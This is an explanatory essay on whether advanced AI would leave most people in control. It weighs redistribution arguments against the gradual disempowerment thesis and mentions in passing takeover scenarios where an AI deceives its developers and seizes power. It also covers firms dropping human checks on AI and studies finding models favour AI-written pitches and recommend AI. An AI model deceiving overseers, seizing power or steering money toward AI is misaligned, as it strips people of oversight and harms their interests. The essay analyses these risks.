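# Would advanced AI leave most people in control? The optimistic and pessimistic views compared

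## What it would mean for people to stay in control

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that could do nearly all of today's paid work more cheaply than people can. If they succeed, most people will need something other than wages to live on. They may also lose influence over employers and governments, since much of that influence comes from their work. Optimists expect governments, investors and donors to spread the gains, so that people live well without jobs. Pessimists expect people to lose their influence to a few owners and officials, or to institutions that AI systems run. The two camps often address different questions, because people can live very well without having any say in how their country works.

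Qatar is a small Gulf monarchy rich in oil and gas. In 2022 its emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, guaranteed retired citizens at least 15,000 riyals a month plus a housing allowance of 4,000, about $5,200 in total (Doha News, *Qatar announces new retirement pension plan*, 2022). *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) puts the minimum at over $5,700 and the early retirement age at 50. It was written for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, and it presents Qatar as an example of how everyone might live afterwards. Migrants make up about 94% of the country's workforce, but the citizens, who make up the other 6%, receive most of the welfare benefits.

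The same pensioner cannot change the government. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights and civil liberties, gives Qatar 7 points out of 40 for political rights in *Qatar* (2026). The emir holds all executive and legislative authority, and the state permits no political parties. The country's pension authority presented even the pension as a favour, part of the emir's "generous patronage", according to the state news agency QNA's *Retirement Authority Applauds HH the Amir's Decision Increasing Pensions of Retirees* (2022). A retiree who thought the sum too small, or who lost it under a later decree, would have no party to join and no opposition to vote for.

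Qataris have elected members of their national advisory body, the Shura Council, only once, in 2021. A referendum in November 2024 ended those elections, with a turnout of 84% and 90.6% of valid votes in favour, according to International IDEA's *Stability or Elections*. The emir's view was that the Council "is not a representative parliament in a democratic system", however its members were chosen. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, takes the result as a sign of popular trust in the leadership. That may be right, but the vote was held three weeks after the proposal, in a country without opposition parties, so it is weak evidence of what people would choose after a real debate. Even people who willingly give up a vote have no vote if they later change their minds.

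The example shows only that people can live comfortably without having much control. Whether oil money is the reason Qataris have so little say is a separate, disputed question.

### How people exert control today

Control here means people's ability to change how the economy and the state treat them, by voting, spending, owning, working, refusing or protesting. It is a matter of degree, and people mostly have it as a group, because a single voter or striker decides little. According to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Freedom House report* (2026), only 21% of the world's people live in countries that Freedom House rates Free, down from 46% two decades ago. "Staying in control" therefore overstates how much control many people have now.

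*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that most later pessimists start from, describes two kinds of ways people keep institutions serving their interests. Some are explicit, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or giving money to a cause. The other kind is what the paper calls implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they cannot run without people's work and cooperation. The paper gives the example of a cup of coffee. Nobody in the supply chain has to set out to make the economy serve coffee drinkers, because farmers, hauliers and baristas supply the coffee mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it because they also do work that somebody wants.

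Some of these channels would close if nobody needed human work:

- **Wages and strikes.** A strike hurts an employer who cannot easily replace the strikers. The same goes for demanding better pay, or for refusing to work in an industry one thinks harmful.
- **Taxes and military service.** Governments that live on taxes from people's work have a reason to keep those people productive and reasonably cooperative. Governments that need soldiers have a reason to keep the population they recruit from on their side.
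- **Refusal to obey.** Clerks, police officers and soldiers can decline to carry out an order. This restrains a ruler only as long as the ruler needs human beings to carry orders out.

Consumers can influence companies by boycotting brands, but only if they have money to spend, and most people get theirs from a job. If dividends or government benefits replaced wages, consumers would keep this influence. With benefits, though, their influence would depend on whoever decides the benefits.

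People don't need a job to vote or own property. Retired people vote, and a shareholder who has never worked still collects dividends. But officials have to count the ballots and carry out the resulting laws, and courts have to enforce property rights. Optimists generally expect them to keep doing so. Pessimists suspect that officials and courts have honoured these claims partly because the people making them were also workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Protest is an intermediate case. People don't need jobs to form a large crowd, but much of the crowd's force comes from the work it disrupts and from the reluctance of police to attack it.

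People whose work is indispensable don't always have control. Qatar's migrants do almost all the country's work, but as noncitizens they have no political rights. Freedom House gives the country 1 point out of 4 for trade union freedom. Work gives people leverage when they can withhold it together, and a state can prevent that. So the pessimists' premise can only be that being needed has helped people win and keep control where they had some room to organise.

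### Who could end up holding control

Three broad outcomes are possible, and real countries could fall between them.

| Who holds control | What it would look like | Could most people still be well off? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | Voters can replace governments and change taxes; ownership of the machines is widespread | Yes, and they could act if they were not |
| A few people | A small group of owners or officials commands the AI systems and needs little cooperation from anyone else | Yes, for as long as the few choose to share |
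| No human, effectively | AI systems make the decisions that count; people may keep their offices and ballots, but these no longer change what happens | Yes, for as long as the institutions go on providing for them |

The answer in the last column is "yes" in all three rows, so we can't tell from a forecast of high living standards who would be in charge.

A few rulers might not need to be very generous to keep everyone else comfortable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, the blogger Scott Alexander calculates that if the economy grew 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million, and people with no savings would stay as well off as they are now if 1% of wealth reached them through charity or government. (He estimates that the United States now redistributes about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.) This assumes that savings grow in step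 with the economy and that the prices of land, food and energy do not rise much faster than other prices. Even if those assumptions hold, Alexander still considers disempowerment, coups and oligarchy serious concerns, but he thinks they have more to do with democracy and freedom than with personal poverty.

The line between the bottom row and the others is harder to draw, because people often hand decisions to machines without losing anything important. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. A minister who signs laws that an AI system drafted still has control if she can tell a bad draft from a good one, reject it, and get officials to act on the rejection, but not if she can only sign.

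They define permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic means of regaining it. They add that this could happen while people survive and prosper. However, the definition applies to humanity as a whole, so a world commanded by a dozen people might not meet it, even though nearly everyone would have lost control. The table therefore treats this case separately, in its middle row.

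### Full automation and the division of income

Full automation means that machines can do every economically useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labour tasks, including physical ones and any new ones that appear later. Some people could still work under full automation, because the term refers only to what machines can do and at what cost.

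The cost of using a machine puts a ceiling on pay for the same work. If a machine can do a day's bookkeeping for $5, a firm that cares only about the books will not pay a person $50 for it. Barnett and colleagues, who are firmly optimistic, accept that wages could collapse under full automation, possibly to less than a person needs to survive. Their optimism depends on people having other sources of income.

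Economists divide national income into the labour share, which goes to people for their work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of productive assets such as buildings, machines and software. Workers' pay can rise even as the labour share falls. If an economy's income grows from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share drops from 60% to 10%, the amount workers receive rises from 60 to 100. They are better off, but they now receive a small part of the income instead of most of it.

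Kulveit and colleagues start with two American figures: consumer spending of around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year) and a labour share of around 60%. They argue that, together, these figures describe an economy in which people mostly produce things for other people.

The spending figure holds up reasonably well. Official data in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database put it at 67.8% in the first quarter of 2024 (*Shares of gross domestic product*, 2024). It has not always been so steady, and was almost 82% in 1932 and under 63% in 1941, according to the annual series (*Shares of gross domestic product*, 2025).

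The labour share has been less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. They describe it as remarkably stable for over a century, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure has been falling for decades. It reached 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Revisions move these numbers by a few tenths of a point; the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had earlier put the second quarter at 52.8%. Part of the gap between these figures and 60% arises because the Bureau's headline figures leave out farms and government. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decline to weaker unions and the move of factories abroad, and only more recently to automation and perhaps AI, so the record low is not good evidence that AI has already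 begun to push workers out.

Kulveit and colleagues see two possible outcomes for people if the labour share did fall towards zero. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off through investments or government payments, but their influence shrinks. The economy would look healthy, which might hide this loss of influence. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, even if the economy is rich by standard measures, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The Qatari pensioner's position resembles relative disempowerment. It is precarious because someone without control has little means of stopping a slide into absolute disempowerment.

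### Where the two views part

Optimists and pessimists usually agree that AI may come to replace most human work and that output may grow enormously. Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate, and Kulveit and colleagues include substantial growth in their milder scenario. Some people instead expect human work to remain. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, for example, argues that forecasts of mass unemployment rest on elementary economic errors.

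Among those who accept the premise, the disagreement comes down to five points:

1. **Whether governments would still serve people whose work they do not need.** Barnett and colleagues observe that rich countries already redistribute on a massive scale, though the wealthy have every incentive to prevent it. Pessimists reply that those governments needed their citizens all along. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander summarises another writer's version of this argument: democracies redistribute partly out of self-interest, because national power depends on a strong economy.
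2. **Whether past technological progress is a reliable guide.** Machines helped to end child labour and made societies rich enough to support people who do not work. Earlier machines, however, took over particular tasks and left the rest to people, and full automation would leave no such remainder.
3. **Whether owning capital would be enough.** A small holding could grow into a comfortable income. That does nothing for people who own nothing, and it is not obvious that a small shareholder would have influence as well as income.
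4. **Whether governments could tax and share the gains.** Optimists think that a thin slice of a vastly larger economy would do. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what comes with it, since a state that hands out most people's income also gains leverage over them.
5. **Whether people could keep steering.** Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and at too large a scale, for close human oversight. They also think that institutions could drift away from what people want even if every single system did as its users asked. An optimist about control has to explain how people would notice the drift, and what they could still do about it.

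## The case that governments and the wealthy would share AI's gains

Optimists such as Barnett and colleagues expect most people to live far better than they do now, even if wages collapse. Most people today get most of their income from work, but they also get income from investments, rent and government payments such as pensions, which these optimists expect to be very large after full automation.

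Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in this conclusion, and their essay for Mechanize ends by inviting software engineers to join the company. But their argument relies mostly on history and public statistics, which anyone can check.

### Living well without wages

Barnett and colleagues' main precedent is child labour. In farming societies, children helped from about the age of five because their families needed the work. Reapers, steel ploughs and factory machines then raised what adults could produce. Families that no longer needed their children's wages stopped sending them to work, and governments outlawed child labour and set up public schools. Barnett and colleagues grant that politics played a part, but they think the new wealth made it possible to end child labour. They expect adults to stop working in the same way, and suggest that the law may one day treat human labour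 as superfluous or even inhumane.

Public spending has moved in the same direction. In developed countries, social spending (pensions, health care, housing, unemployment and family benefits) has risen from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. Much of it supports old people, disabled people and parents of small children, who find a job a heavy burden and whose work adds relatively little to the economy. Under full automation nobody's work would add much, so optimists expect governments to support everyone as they already support pensioners. The comparison with children is less reassuring than it looks, though, because children had parents to feed them, and governments that built schools wanted the skilled workers those schools would produce.

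Barnett and colleagues also estimate that if AI multiplied US GDP by ten and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could close the funding gap in Social Security (the public pension system), lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying roughly 270 million adults that much would cost about $40 trillion a year, more than the whole American economy produces today but only about 13% of an economy ten times as large. The weak step is assuming that revenue would keep pace with GDP, because the government now raises much of its money from wages. If wages collapsed, it would have to collect far more from profits and other capital income just to keep its present share of GDP.

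Barnett and colleagues think the wealthy could not stop governments from sharing AI's gains. They cite research finding that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote, and argue that if the wealthy could coordinate against progressive taxes and welfare programmes, they would have abolished both long ago. This is good evidence that money does not simply override votes in today's democracies, but weaker evidence about a country where the rich no longer need employees and voters have no leverage beyond their votes.

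People who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might lead dreary lives or even starve. Barnett and colleagues call this risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but most people live in other countries.

### How small a share would be enough

Scott Alexander calculates in Astral Codex Ten that if the economy grows 100-fold, 1% of it would equal everything produced today. That would be enough to keep people as well off as they are now, on average, even if they had no other income. If the economy grows a million-fold, the share needed is 0.0001%. He describes 100-fold growth as the scale of the Industrial Revolution and million-fold growth as the scale of colonising the solar system. His sums don't depend on any particular tax or programme.

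He compares the 1% with the 25% of income that Americans already redistribute through government and the 2% they redistribute through charity. He gives no source for either figure, but the charity figure is about the right size. Individuals in the United States gave $392 billion to charity in 2024, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). That is a little over 1% of GDP, before counting gifts from companies and foundations. By his figures, the government could cut the share of income it redistributes to a twenty-fifth of the present level and still deliver the 1%.

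The comparison has two problems. First, Alexander's 1% is a share of wealth, while the 25% and the 2% are shares of income. If people without savings received 1% of the economy's income every year, they would have as much to live on as everyone has today, but if they received a single gift of 1% of all wealth, they would need to invest it and live on the returns. Second, much of what governments and charities now give out does not go to people with nothing. Public pensions also go to the middle class, and a lot of charity goes to churches, universities and hospitals. Neither problem defeats the argument, because 25% is so much larger than 1%, but present redistribution is not a ready-made system for supporting people who have no income at all.

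Even Rudolf Laine, a pessimist whose essay on AI and inequality Alexander had earlier answered in Astral Codex Ten, calculated that if American billionaires became roughly 70,000 times richer than now, 1% of their wealth could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Those gifts would total $4,000 trillion for 8 billion people. Becoming that rich would take about 16 doublings, or less than a decade if their wealth doubled every few months.

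If AI is powerful enough, Laine worries less about poverty than about a society that stops changing, in which the people who hold capital at the start keep their advantage permanently and nobody else can work their way up.

### Why sharing might get easier

Governments limit redistribution today partly because it can discourage work, which reduces output. If a tax takes half of every extra dollar a nurse earns, she may turn down an extra shift, and if benefits are generous, some people may not look for a job. Under full automation, people who chose not to work would not reduce output much, since machines could do the work. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025, written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel), considers this the most important reason sharing should become easier. A state would no longer need to let people keep a large part of their earnings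 to encourage hard work and new businesses.

Trammell and Patel also expect ideas of fairness to favour redistribution. Many people accept that a surgeon earns more than they do, because she trained for years and works long hours. They are less willing to accept a large income from inherited wealth, and once machines did all the work, most large incomes would come from owning things. Alexander similarly predicts that voters may oppose wealth taxes now, while the economy still needs capitalists, but change their minds when faced with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". If governments remain strong enough to make AI companies obey them, he thinks it "pretty likely" that they would tax such fortunes heavily enough to eventually bring about equality.

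Trammell and Patel point out, however, that taxing capital to fund redistribution discourages saving, and that this would slow growth more than it does today because an automated economy grows by building more machines. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants roughly equal incomes, which would require high taxes. It matters much less for Alexander's purpose, because a tax that raised 1% of income would hardly change how much anyone saves. Owners could also move their capital abroad to avoid tax, which Trammell and Patel consider a bigger obstacle. They expect sharing to get easier only "as long as democracy lasts".

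### What AI company leaders have promised

Several of the people who stand to become richest from AI say they want everyone to benefit. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, forecasts a "universal high income", according to Fortune (2026), though this forecast doesn't commit him to anything.

*Built for broad benefit*, by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, sets the goal that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", which is a weaker promise than a share. The company's earlier policy proposals, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), include a public fund that could pay returns directly to citizens, but leave open where the fund's money would come from. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested that companies above a certain size hand over 2.5% of their market value in shares every year, according to Noema's *OpenAI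 Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Some critics see OpenAI's policy proposals as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Sharon Goldman (2026).

The most specific pledge comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that all of the company's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars at the time, and the company has committed to match those donations. Amodei gives no timetable, and he does not think donations will be enough. He calls for progressive taxation, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he adds that if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He thinks the main economic problem would then be sharing the benefits,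 because growth would need little attention.

Self-interest plays some part in these promises. American billionaires are working out their own remedies for inequality because they are "anxious to defuse a populist revolt", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Amodei similarly tells his fellow billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

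In the short run this makes the promises more believable, since fear as well as generosity gives people a reason to keep their word. But the fear depends on voters and crowds being able to hurt the rich. If AI took that ability away, generosity would be the only remaining reason to keep the promises.

### What large donors have given so far

Some of the same people have made similar promises before. In 2010 Bill Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Zuckerberg's wife, Priscilla Chan, have all signed it.

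The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that would rather tax large fortunes than rely on philanthropy, examined the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the Giving Pledge in its first year. It estimated that only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half their wealth, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. Of the original signers, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. Zuckerberg and Chan were about thirty times as rich as when they signed. Of the 22 American signers who had died, including those who joined later, eight had given away half or more, although lawyers were still settling some of the estates.

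The institute calls the pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable", which is harsher than its numbers justify. Signers may wait until they die to give, so living signers have not broken their promise. More importantly for Alexander's argument, the original signers had given about $206 billion, while those who were still billionaires held $908 billion. As a group they had therefore given away somewhat under a fifth of their wealth, which is far below half but also far above 1%.

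A few people account for much of this. Buffett alone has given more than $60 billion, according to a profile of the financier George Soros in Fortune (2026), and that is only 30% of his fortune. Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his. Most billionaires have made no such promise. The 110 American signers who are still billionaires make up about 13% of all American billionaires.

Two advisers to technology donors, writing in Fortune (2026), say their clients sincerely want to give, and blame the weak follow-through on inadequate infrastructure for giving away very large sums. If they are right, better advice and better organisations would help, though advisers have an interest in saying so.

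About 80% of the original signers' gifts went to private foundations, which the donor or the donor's family often controls. American law generally requires these foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel expect investment returns under full automation to be many times higher than that, so the rule would do little to limit their growth. A foundation that earned 30% a year and spent 5% would be about nine times as large after ten years. Its annual giving would also have grown about ninefold, so its beneficiaries need not lose out, but its trustees would control far more of the economy than before.

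The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI's business when the company reorganised in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and that stake was worth about $130 billion. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor (2026), expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.8% of the stake. One of its programmes covers jobs and the economic effects of AI, but the announced plans do not include regular payments to the public.

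Such payments would also be small. Shared among 8 billion people, $130 billion is about $16 each. If the stake grew 100-fold, it would be worth about $1,600 per person, and spending 5% of it a year would pay everyone $80. Other AI fortunes would add to this. According to an opinion piece in DT Next, the writer Nan Ransohoff estimates that AI wealth could soon raise American charitable giving by up to $100 billion a year. Divided among American adults alone, that would be about $370 each per year. At anything like today's scale, charity can pay for research and help particular groups, but only governments could replace most people's wages. Laine's billionaires could do so too, but only after their wealth had doubled many times.

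### Hardship before the growth arrives

The sums all describe an economy that has already grown. How long people would have to wait depends on how fast it grows. Amodei has suggested that AI might bring sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year, while some forecasts have the economy doubling within months. Constant growth would give these waiting times:

| Growth needed | At 3% a year | At 10% a year | At 20% a year | Doubling every six months |
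|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (Barnett and colleagues' $150,000 a year) | 78 years | 24 years | 13 years | 1.7 years |
| 100-fold (Alexander's 1%) | 156 years | 48 years | 25 years | 3.3 years |
| 16 doublings of billionaire wealth (Laine's $500,000) | 375 years | 116 years | 61 years | 8 years |
| Million-fold (Alexander's 0.0001%) | 467 years | 145 years | 76 years | 10 years |

Even if the economy grew 20% a year, which no large economy has sustained for long, a person who lost her job at 40 would be 65 before Alexander's 1% was enough. Until then, supporting her and others like her would take a larger share. Workers now receive between 50% and 60% of national income, so if wages disappeared when the economy had only doubled, replacing workers' current pay would take more than a quarter of the new total, on top of existing government redistribution.

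Barnett and colleagues reply that mass unemployment and enormous growth would have to arrive together, because if machines can do most people's jobs, companies can build many more of the machines. That is plausible for full automation, but people could lose their jobs well before then. AI might replace translators, accountants and programmers while builders and nurses still had work and total output grew only a little faster than usual. Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

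Alexander accepts this objection. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that people in the industries AI reaches first "may have a very bad time", and that there could be a great many of them. He disputes only that they would stay poor for good, and he recommends having savings. But for people who cannot save, the case for sharing depends on what governments would do in the first ten or twenty years, when the cost of sharing would still be high.

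### Donors who want something in return

Alexander expects rich people to meet his 1% target partly because many of those getting rich from AI have said they are interested in charity. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he joked that the worst outcome for his readers would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies, since Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. He later wrote that he had got the tone wrong.

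Some pessimists object that powerful people want more than to be generous. Some also enjoy status or having others at their mercy. A fortune large enough to make kindness cheap also makes cruelty cheap, and a donor who supports a million people can tell them how to live.

An optimist can answer that if the amounts needed are small enough, a few willing donors could support everyone, however unpleasant other rich people are. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a distant future in which each plutocrat rules a colony on another planet, and suggests that they would compete for subjects by offering better living conditions. This could work if people were free to leave and had somewhere to go. But a ruler who doesn't need workers has less reason to compete for subjects, and one who wants to dominate people has a reason to stop them leaving. The competition argument therefore assumes that people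 still have at least one means of control, the ability to refuse a ruler's terms.

Donors can also change their minds. OpenAI once limited its investors to a return of 100 times their money, with all further profit going to its nonprofit arm. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, because if AI took over most of the economy, nearly all the gains would go to the nonprofit. When the company proposed to drop the limit, he suspected that investors would take the gains and the public would get some money for hospitals. The nonprofit's 26% stake may bring in more than the old arrangement would have if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but it would be worth much less in the extreme case, even with the extra shares. OpenAI made this change while courts, regulators and the press could still put pressure on it.

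Government benefits are harder to withdraw in a democracy, because recipients vote. The long rise in social spending that Barnett and colleagues describe suggests that voters defend what they have. Giving people assets would protect them further, since a government or donor can stop a monthly payment more easily than it can take back shares. Trammell and Patel favour redistributing capital itself because doing so would spread power as well as income. All of these protections depend on courts and officials continuing to enforce them.

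### Whether recipients would have a say

Alexander's 1% is the same whether voters set it, a ruler grants it as the emir of Qatar grants pensions, or donors pay it for as long as they choose. It is an estimate of how much people would need and doesn't address what they could do if the payments stopped.

Most people could keep their living standards and still lose one kind of influence. Consumer spending now makes up about 68% of American GDP, so companies have to care what ordinary customers want. If the economy grew 100-fold while everyone outside a small group of owners lived exactly as well as today, the majority's spending would shrink to less than 1% of the economy. Even a boycott by all of them would barely affect most businesses.

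Amodei also worries about influence, writing that a small group could come to control government policy through its wealth, while ordinary citizens "have no influence because they lack economic leverage". He thinks that the people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away their power as well as their wealth. He and his co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, but the pledge does not cover power.

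## The case that people would lose influence without any takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody set out to take it from them. In the process they call gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and private individuals hand one task after another to AI systems that do it better or more cheaply, until people have little influence over the institutions they live under. Most research on catastrophic risks from AI has dealt with sudden takeovers, in which a system deceives its developers and then seizes power. Gradual disempowerment requires no deception and no sudden leap in what AI can do.

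The paper first appeared in January 2025. That July the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published a version under the blunter title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. This version was a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting new results.

The argument is that people could lose influence even if every AI system were aligned, meaning that it did what its developer or user intended. If every taxpayer had an AI accountant that found every lawful way to lower their tax bill, each accountant would be doing what its client wanted, but together they could leave the government short of money.

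### The argument in six steps

The paper makes six claims, each building on the ones before:

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them serving people: deliberate control, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and implicit alignment, which comes from their need for human work and thought.
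3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, such as designing apps to be addictive. AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps the means to stay alive. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

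The third claim is the most open to dispute, because people can vote without having a job. But deliberate control, such as voting, often relies on implicit alignment. Suppose a ministry introduces a cruel rule for disability benefits. Voters can punish the government at the next election only if they know about the rule, and they may learn of it because a clerk leaked a memo or complained to a journalist. If software processes all the claims, people can still vote, but there is no clerk to expose the rule.

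The paper suggests that people underestimate implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it. That may be true, but the same lack of examples means nobody has observed what happens when implicit alignment disappears.

### How the economy could stop serving people

In the economy, the process starts with competition between firms. Suppose two freight companies have AI systems that can negotiate a contract in seconds, but one requires a manager to approve every contract, which takes an hour. By then the customer has often signed with the other company. The slower company can drop the approval, make it a formality or keep losing business.

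*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes much the same process, which it calls "erosion of control". It predicts that firms will replace human managers because keeping them would bring "immediate economic disadvantage". It also argues that firms could not easily reverse this later, because once essential infrastructure runs on AI and people have lost the skills to run it themselves, removing the AI could cause a collapse.

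*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a more exact version of this argument. It compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. Computing power keeps pushing the first cost down, while the second depends on human time and experience, which are hard to increase. So the range of tasks AI can do grows faster than the range people can afford to check. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, a firm can profit by using AI without checking its work, and much of the cost of hidden errors falls on others.

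Catalini and colleagues also think that relying on people to check AI's work is unstable, because fewer people will be able to do it well. Junior lawyers and programmers learn judgement by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer experts twenty years later. Today's experts also help train AI systems to replace them by recording what they know. Using one AI system to check another may not help much if both miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises rapidly but people have less and less influence over it.

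This result depends on human checking staying expensive, which Catalini and colleagues do not think is inevitable. They recommend better monitoring tools, new ways of training people, and liability rules that make firms pay when unchecked AI causes harm. If an insurer refused to cover the freight company that skipped approvals, competition would favour the company that kept its manager. But even a well-checked system does what the firm wants, which may not be what the public wants.

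Competition also affects whom firms sell to. Most households spend what they earn, so a firm that wants to sell a lot has to make things that working people will buy. If wages fell towards zero, and dividends and government payments did not make up the difference, firms would profit more by selling to one another.

AI systems would also make more of the purchases, and there is some evidence that this could put people at a disadvantage. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Kulveit, 2025) tested whether language models' choices depend on whether a person or a model wrote the sales pitch. On average, the models chose the item with the AI-written pitch more often than people did.

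In a 2024 preprint of the study, Laurito and colleagues gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the product with the GPT-4 description 88% of the time, whereas human research assistants preferred the GPT-4 description only 28% of the time. With summaries of scientific papers, GPT-4 chose its own 77% of the time, but people also preferred them 60% of the time, so the models may partly have been responding to better writing. The human sample was small and the models are now old. Some of the models also strongly favoured whichever option came first, although the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

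*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found a related tendency in models' advice. Asked open-ended questions about what to study, where to invest or what kind of company to start, models included AI in most of their lists and usually ranked it first when they did. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. Neither study shows that AI systems are acting in their own interest, but both suggest that if people delegated millions of purchases and investments to them, small biases could move a lot of money towards AI without anyone having decided on it.

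Kulveit and colleagues expect an economy to produce what its main buyers want. If those buyers were AI-run firms, it would make more chips, power stations and data centres, and relatively fewer of the things people want. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become the main producers and consumers worldwide, and share prices mostly reflect industries in which robots serve robots. A rising stock market would then be a poor guide to how people were doing.

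This part of the argument has a gap. Firms buy chips and electricity to make a profit, which belongs to their owners. If the owners are people, they can eventually spend it on things people want. Production could permanently shift away from what people want only if owners kept reinvesting nearly all their profit, if they lost control of what their companies did, or if AI systems came to own property.

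*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) analyzes the last of these cases with a growth model. AI systems respect people's property but build up capital of their own, so a human economy and an AI economy grow side by side. The human economy stagnates by comparison, and its share of the total shrinks towards zero. Inequality among people may fall, because nearly all the new wealth goes to AI systems.

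A made-up example shows how this leads to relative disempowerment. Suppose the human economy grows by 2% a year, and an AI economy that starts at one-twentieth of its size grows by 30%. After 30 years people have 81% more than they started with but account for only about 1.4% of all economic activity. Few businesses then have any reason to care what people want, even though nobody has become poorer.

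Absolute disempowerment would require the two economies to compete for the same scarce necessities. For example, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year at 15 cents each pays $1,500. If AI-run firms could earn $1 from each kilowatt-hour, they could bid the price up to nearly $1, and the household's bill would approach $10,000. Even if the household's income had doubled in the meantime, that might not cover the increase.

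High prices would also give companies a reason to build more power stations, and a government could reserve electricity for homes. So the absolute version holds only if the shortage lasts and the government fails to act. A land shortage would be harder to fix than an energy shortage, because nobody can make much more land.

### How culture could drift

Culture here includes news, art, religion, political ideas and everyday habits. Until recently, only people produced it, chose which parts to pass on and made up its audience. AI systems now write articles and compose songs, recommendation systems select what billions of people see, and machines also process some of what is published, as when assistants summarise web pages for their users.

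People's need to survive has kept culture within certain limits. If a movement persuaded everyone to give up farming, its members would starve, and its ideas would die with them or change. The researcher Tom Davidson disputes other parts of the argument, but he praises this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, noting that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete. With machines doing the farming, a movement could last for generations even if it made its members helpless or miserable.

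AI could also improve culture, for example by giving lonely people company or helping them find reliable information, and people could still switch off what they disliked. The worry is that when everyone makes these choices separately, systems that hold people's attention will spread if they make more money than systems that inform them, even though many users would prefer the informative ones on reflection. Human-made media already has this problem, and AI would speed it up.

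### How the state could stop needing its citizens

If AI-run firms paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the government's work, including policing and defence, a state could function without much cooperation from its population. Other pessimists have developed the point about tax into a theory called the intelligence curse, which compares such states with those that depend on oil revenue.

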